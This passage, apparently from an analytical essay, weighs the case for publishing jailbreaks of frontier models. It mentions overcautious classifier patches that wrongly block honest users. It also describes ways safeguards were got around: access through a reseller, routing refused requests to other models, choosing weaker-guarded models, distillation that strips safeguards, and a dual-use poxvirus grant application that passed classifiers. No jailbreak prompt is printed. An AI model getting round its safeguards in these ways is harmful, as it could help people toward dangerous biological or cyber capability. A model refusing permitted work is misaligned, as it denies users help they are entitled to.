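The case against publishing a jailbreak is therefore weak if it only produces insults, pornography, simple scams or information that a search engine can find, but much stronger if it unlocks abilities that only a few well-guarded models have.

In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries the company doesn't serve. The platform's developer arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

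In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because of the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help. Someone with a working jailbreak for a stronger model might have got far more help. Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists meant harm, but a person who did would face the same limits.

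The Chinese developer Zhipu also ran into these limits when it tried to train its own model on Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems. Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards would have achieved more if the other models had been equally well protected.

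The gap in ability between models with safeguards and models without them may not last. Anthropic says its research found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when few of the answers concern those subjects. The copy lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging such copying, but if it is right, some abilities will reach open-weight models sooner. A jailbreak that is dangerous to publish today could then add almost no risk if published a year from now.

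Some users also get valuable help from strong models without a jailbreak, which keeping jailbreaks secret does nothing to prevent. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, which took about an hour. Claude's classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

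### Tighter safeguards and public alarm

Published jailbreaks could also do harm indirectly, by leading companies to tighten safeguards so much that they obstruct legitimate work. But the best-documented restrictions had causes other than public posts. Anthropic issued its June 2026 cybersecurity patch in response to Amazon's private report, and it restricted biology on Fable 5 because it could no longer rule out its models giving meaningful help with dangerous research.

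A private report can lead to the same classifier as a public post, but publication makes the patch more urgent. A company that has to stop a public jailbreak immediately has less time to collect harmless examples and test for false positives, so the first version of the patch probably wrongly blocks more requests from honest users. An embargo would prevent most of these extra errors.

Anthropic now thinks better classifiers will not be enough for the hardest cases in biology, because someone developing a painkiller and someone developing a poison can ask the same question, and nobody can reliably infer their intentions from it. That problem would exist even if nobody had ever published a jailbreak. Anthropic therefore wants to offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programs for trusted users. This would spare approved researchers many refusals, but people without a well-known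 employer might struggle to get in.

The other worry is that trivial jailbreaks cause needless public alarm. There is little direct evidence of how posts like Pliny's about Fable 5 affect public opinion or policy. Security companies can spread alarm too. ZeroFox passed on the June 10 claim about Fable 5 in an alert within a week. Cato Networks, which sells security products, calls Trim's story a blueprint that the whole criminal underground is starting to follow.

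Conversely, if people keep hearing trivial claims that every new model has been "jailbroken" within a day, and nothing terrible follows, they may ignore a report of a dangerous jailbreak. Jailbreakers could reduce both risks without revealing the prompt by stating what the model helped with and whether a weaker model would have done the same.
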